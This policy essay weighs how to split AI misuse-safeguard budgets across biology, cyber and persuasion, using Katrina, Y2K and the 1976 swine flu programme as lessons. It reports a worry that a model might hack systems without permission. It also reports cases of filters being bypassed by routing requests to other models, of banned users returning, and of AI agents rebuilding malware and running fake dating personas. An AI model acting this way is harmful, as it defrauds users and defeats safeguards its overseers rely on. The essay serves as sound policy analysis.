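The three largest grant programmes, all focused on terrorism, got almost $2.4 billion in 2005. Programmes for all kinds of emergency, including grants for ordinary firefighting, got about $960 million. Both groups had grown since 2001, but the terrorism programmes had grown faster.

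When GAO completed its report in July 2005, the Department of Homeland Security was planning around 15 emergency scenarios, 12 of them terrorist attacks, and had not ranked them by risk. Without a ranking, officials couldn't tell whether the next dollar would do more against a bomb or a flood. Officials in ten of the 69 departments and state offices that GAO interviewed pointed out that they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

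Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast the following month. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, describes some effects of the restrictions on the money. The head of homeland security in New Orleans had asked to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats for police and firefighters to use in flood rescues, but was refused. Alabama ran about 50 emergency exercises a year, and state officials said that federal funding rules required almost all of them to involve terrorism.

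The federal disaster agency, FEMA, had also lost capacity. Its national response teams had once trained together regularly, but their funding ran out after 2002 and they lost their dedicated communications equipment. When the storm hit, about 500 of the agency's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant. The inquiry's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, found that officials seemed to be "waiting for the disaster that fit their plans".

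The evidence that terrorism spending caused the failure is weaker than these examples suggest. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted emergency services to have were useful in both attacks and other disasters. The House inquiry concluded that terrorism grants could still pay for equipment with other uses. In 2004 they paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment, including $925 million for communications.

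FEMA's director said the agency's basic operating budget had fallen by 14.8% since 2003, but senior officials denied any cut and said the money had moved along with certain functions. Katrina was also so large that it might have overwhelmed even a better-funded agency. Even after the storm, GAO reported that little was known about how states had used their federal preparedness money or how they judged its effectiveness.

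Refusing the boats was still a clear misallocation, because they were cheap and New Orleans faced an obvious risk of flooding. Zhuang and Bier concluded from their model that the department's strong emphasis on terrorism "may have been misplaced". The same could happen with AI if a frightening cyberattack led a government to fund only cyber projects and refuse small requests from public health laboratories. A grant programme can lower this risk by letting applicants spend part of the money on any domain if they show how much harm the spending would prevent.

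### Concentrating on one domain or keeping a minimum in each

The worked example favours spreading money across the domains because the first units of spending in each achieve the most. Many safeguards don't work that way. A half-built vaccine platform protects nobody, and an investigations team can't catch anyone until it has staff and data.

Suppose the first 2 units spent in any domain cover only setup and prevent nothing. The planner should then divide the budget between biology and cyber and spend nothing on persuasion, which leaves a loss of 20.5. Leaving persuasion out is still best even if its true loss is 20, because setting up in a third domain would use 2 units that do more good in the other two.

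Small funders have a further reason to concentrate on one domain. A foundation that adds $10 million to a field where governments spend billions will hardly reduce what the next dollar achieves there, so it can put everything into the domain with the highest return. It can also build more expertise than if it divided its staff among three subjects. Biology is a plausible choice because a single attack could do most of its harm before defenders had any warning.

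When preventive projects are very large, each can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even though funding all of them isn't worthwhile. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two disasters that will each halve a society's future consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption. People would give up 40% to prevent one disaster if they expected the other to happen, so each project passes the test when considered alone. But once they have prevented one, preventing the other is worth only 33% to them, less than the 35% it costs, so the society should prevent only one.

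Starting with the worst disaster can also be a mistake. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, which has three possible disasters, the best plan is to prevent the two lesser ones and accept the one that looked most worth preventing on its own. These results apply to projects that are large compared with the economy, or to a great many smaller ones. They matter to a government considering spending several percent of GDP on AI misuse, but one spending a few billion dollars can mostly ignore them.

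The main argument for a minimum in each domain is that it protects against a bad forecast and adds little regret if the forecast is right. If safeguards work from the first unit, reserving 1 of the 10 units for persuasion produces a regret of 0.04 when the forecast is right, and it cuts the regret from 4.2 to 3.1 when persuasion's true loss is 20. Reserving 2 units cuts that regret to 0.4 but produces a regret of 0.9 when the forecast is right.

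Minimum funding for each domain also helps planners discover their mistakes. If nobody pays to measure how many people covert campaigns reach, a mistaken forecast that persuasion does little harm can go uncorrected for years. This research can be useful on a small budget, unlike a half-built vaccine platform. It also employs a few specialists who could train others if the danger grew.

Guaranteed minimums take up more of a budget when more groups can claim one. One US terrorism grant programme guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of its money, and these minimums used up 40% of the total, according to GAO. Minimums for three domains would be much easier to manage than minimums for over 50 states and territories, but each domain would still have staff and suppliers with a reason to ask for a larger one.

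A national government has a stronger case than a small foundation for setting a minimum for each domain, because it is responsible for all three and others might not cover one it drops. It could reserve around a tenth of its budget for persuasion, mostly for measurement, and divide the remaining budget between biology and cyber by expected return. A small foundation can reasonably leave persuasion out if it has checked that someone else is monitoring it.

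## Judging past bets on cyber, biology and persuasion

Planners need to judge how well they divided past budgets because that affects how they divide the next one. They can't judge by outcomes alone, since a sensible choice can still turn out badly, or a careless one well.

### How to review a decision

Outcome bias is judging a choice by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a doctor who chose to operate on a heart patient, knowing that 8% of such patients die from the operation. People rated the decision more highly when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that the patient had died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

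A fairer review starts with what the planner knew at the time, including the forecasts, the test results and the other options. For example, a review of the June 2026 order that shut down Fable 5 should consider what officials knew about the bypass on 12 June, before Anthropic had repeated the tests. If the chance of danger looked higher than the break-even point then, the safeguard was a reasonable choice even if the danger never appeared.

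The reviewer then asks what would have happened without the safeguard. This is a separate question, because a reasonable safeguard may have prevented nothing.

A single result is still evidence about the forecast, but it is weak. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a serious attack at 5% a year, another puts it at 30%, and the planner trusts them equally. The planner should be only 58% confident in the first adviser after one year without an attack, and 82% confident after five.

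### The year-2000 problem

Many older computers stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these machines would read the year as 1900 and fail. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on checks and repairs. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people decided that the danger had been imaginary.

New Year 2000 would have been quiet whether the Y2K repairs had worked or the danger had been imaginary, so a reviewer needs other evidence. Programmers had found real faults while testing, and the faults they missed could do harm. In Sheffield, one such fault made a hospital computer miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

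Italy and South Korea did much less than the United States to prepare for Y2K and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the American spending was wasted. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since both countries could use software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. It was probably worth repairing critical systems but not checking every minor one.

An AI developer can keep similar evidence by recording the requests its safeguards block. Because most of these are harmless, the developer would also need to investigate a sample and estimate how many came from people who could have done damage.

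### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976, a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. About 45 million people had the vaccine between October and December. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, at a rate of about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

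A rough calculation shows that even a 2% chance of a pandemic was enough to justify preparing, though people often remember the swine flu programme as a fiasco. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) found that experts had privately put the chance at between about 2% and 20%. If a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans and vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths, the benefit would have been $710 billion, at $14.2 million per death. The programme's $135 million cost is worth about $760 million today, so it would have broken even at a probability of about 0.11%. Counting all the deaths of vaccinated people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, around 30, as costs raises the break-even point only to about 0.17%.

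A fairer criticism of officials is that they treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as one decision. They could have made the vaccine and then waited for a second outbreak before giving it to anyone. Suppose waiting would have cut the share of pandemic deaths prevented from 50% to 30%. Vaccinating at once would then have saved 20,000 more people in a pandemic but caused about 30 deaths from the side effect, so it would have been better only if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.15%.

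That test was easy to pass in March. By October, months had passed with no sign of the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix, so the chance may have been much lower. Officials didn't yet know about the side effect, and a reviewer shouldn't blame them for that. But they had not set a date to check whether their original reason for vaccinating everyone still held.

### What voters reward

Politicians have little to gain from preparing well. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US presidential election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness prevented, by the paper's estimate, about $15 of future damage.

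The $15 figure is an average for natural disasters, so it doesn't apply to AI safeguards. The voting result is more relevant. A minister who is quick to restrict AI for fear of being blamed for an attack may still have little reason to pay for hospital backups that voters will never notice.

### Biology: acting before the proof

In 2025, two developers adopted stronger biological safeguards before anyone had shown that their models needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required such safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction, or if Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below that level. Anthropic couldn't show this for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards in May. In July, OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer,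 although it said it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These decisions were reasonable given what was known at the time. OpenAI's o3 had just matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and results from the Active Site laboratory trial were not yet available. Developers can also quickly relax filters that prove unnecessary.

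The later evidence is mixed. The Active Site trial, which used models without their biological filters, suggests that novices posed less danger than the companies feared, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that novices lack hands-on skill. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work, but because he was making explosives, it is weak evidence about whether amateurs could grow viruses.

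*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would do so within two to three years. Because the question combined the present with the near future, the result is weak evidence about whether the models of 2025 were dangerous.

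Anthropic published evidence about real users in September 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a check of 30 days of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some were "dual-use", meaning that the same work could help to make either medicines or weapons. The company also described five individual cases:

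| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military institute | Filters blocked the requests, but the platform the scientists used began sending such requests to other companies' models |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Filters on stronger models left the researcher with two weak ones, which gave mostly clerical help |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
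| Designing drugs from animal venoms | Filters let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Filters let most of the work through |

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The company doesn't know whether even the work at the military institute was intended for weapons, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, said they gave real-world support to concerns that bad actors were trying to use advanced AI covertly.

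The bird flu case is the best evidence that filters limit what a persistent user can get. In the chikungunya case, which shows how they can fail, the platform's operator regained access within days after Anthropic banned the accounts in May. Anthropic chose both cases because they were notable, and it was judging its own safeguards.

These cases also involve trained scientists, whereas the 2025 safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The safeguards may still have been needed, because a model that can't help an expert could still help a beginner.

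The two companies therefore made a reasonable bet, but nobody can yet tell whether it prevented any harm. A reviewer could learn more by investigating what novices asked for when the filters stopped them, and what similar people managed to do with less guarded models. Anthropic has concluded that filters can't separate skilled scientists' good uses from bad ones, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

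### Cyber: acting without a threshold

Anthropic was less willing to commit in advance on hacking. Its May 2025 policy listed cyber operations as an ability the company would investigate, but set no threshold. The company said it didn't yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards should apply, and that defensive uses of the same abilities might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. It was already considering releasing models with these abilities in stages or giving users different levels of access.

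In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed cyber. It gave no explanation, though GovAI suggests the company may have come to see cyberattacks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic continued to test its models' hacking ability but was not obliged to add safeguards, whatever the results.

Waiting in May 2025 was easier to defend than dropping the category in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had documented an attacker using its own models to automate most of an intrusion, and AISI had sharply raised its estimate of the growth in hacking ability. One defence of dropping the category is that the policy covers only the most extreme harms. In the current version, "catastrophic risk" means dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so a large rise in ordinary cybercrime might not qualify.

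In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although no threshold required it to. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company postponed a new model on 30 November because its filters against misuse were not good enough. The company also worried that the model might hack into systems without permission. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended in January.

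The missing threshold apparently made little difference for these models, but it may have mattered more for weaker ones. Between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in serious intrusions. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. In another operation, agents did nearly all the work of collecting over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

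The ability Anthropic was investigating in 2025 included orchestrating "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". If the company had made this wording a threshold, it might have had to put stronger cyber safeguards on its Opus models before these attacks. But the wording referred to destructive attacks, and these groups mostly stole information, so Anthropic could have argued that the threshold didn't apply.

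A threshold also wouldn't have guaranteed that good filters were ready. Anthropic had a threshold for biological weapons and still launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still has no cyber threshold. Anthropic says in the policy that it remains free to take cautionary action in cases the policy doesn't cover, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing a model's development or release to make it safer. None of the recent policy changes listed in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concerns cyber. The company deals with some legal requirements in separate documents, so it may have rules on hacking elsewhere.

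Critics want firmer promises. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's rewritten policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, even if people thought it was binding itself. A practical argument against strict thresholds is that if crossing one forces a company to adopt very expensive safeguards, the company has a reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed it.

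Still, when a threshold is written down, governments and customers know what to expect and can point to it if the company doesn't act. Anthropic's caution in April and November shows what it chose to do then, but is weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

### Persuasion: two opposite bets

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and chose to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, the company tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

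The last of those conditions counts against slow harms, which include most of the feared effects of persuasion. But it isn't obvious that such harms can be remedied, because a country that corrects a false story still can't easily rerun an election.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The new category covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind said the addition built on its research into how AI manipulates people. Anthropic had considered persuasion in its 2025 policy but left it out because it thought the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to justify a commitment.

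Nobody can yet judge OpenAI's bet or Google's, because there is no agreed measure of the harm and it isn't clear how much the two policies differ in practice. If both companies monitor accounts in the same way and release similar models, putting persuasion in a framework may have changed little. To show that it mattered, a reviewer would need to find a model that Google restricted because of its manipulation threshold, or a harmful campaign that OpenAI would have stopped if it had kept persuasion as a category.

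A case in Anthropic's September report shows how difficult this would be. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. They talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks in April 2026, and users who ran out of free messages had to pay to keep chatting. Claude almost never refused, because its instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

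Anthropic eventually found the operation and banned the accounts, which gives some support to OpenAI's reliance on investigations, but by then thousands of people had been deceived. The number of users doesn't show how much money they lost or whether human scammers would have taken as much. Dating fraud is also weak evidence about whether AI can change political beliefs.

### Signs that an allocation is too heavy or too light

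Each of these signs has another possible explanation, which a planner should check before moving money or changing a safeguard.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening a filter doesn't lead to more successful misuse | Too heavy | Whether investigators would notice the misuse |
| Trials of unguarded models keep finding little uplift | Too heavy | Whether the trials are large enough and use current models |
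| Attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere | Too heavy on that safeguard | Whether the alternative works as well, and whether the domain needs a different kind of protection |
| Nobody can say what evidence would end a restriction | Too heavy | Whether the harm would be permanent if the restriction ended too soon |
| Investigators find serious misuse of models below the threshold for stronger safeguards | Too light | Whether the attackers could have done as much without AI |
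| Banned users return within days | Too light | Whether they regain the dangerous abilities or only ordinary access |
| A developer has to delay a model or block whole subjects because its filters aren't ready | Too light on preparation | Whether the model's abilities could have been foreseen |
| Nobody measures the harm in a domain | Unknown, so fund measurement first | Whether another organisation already collects the data |
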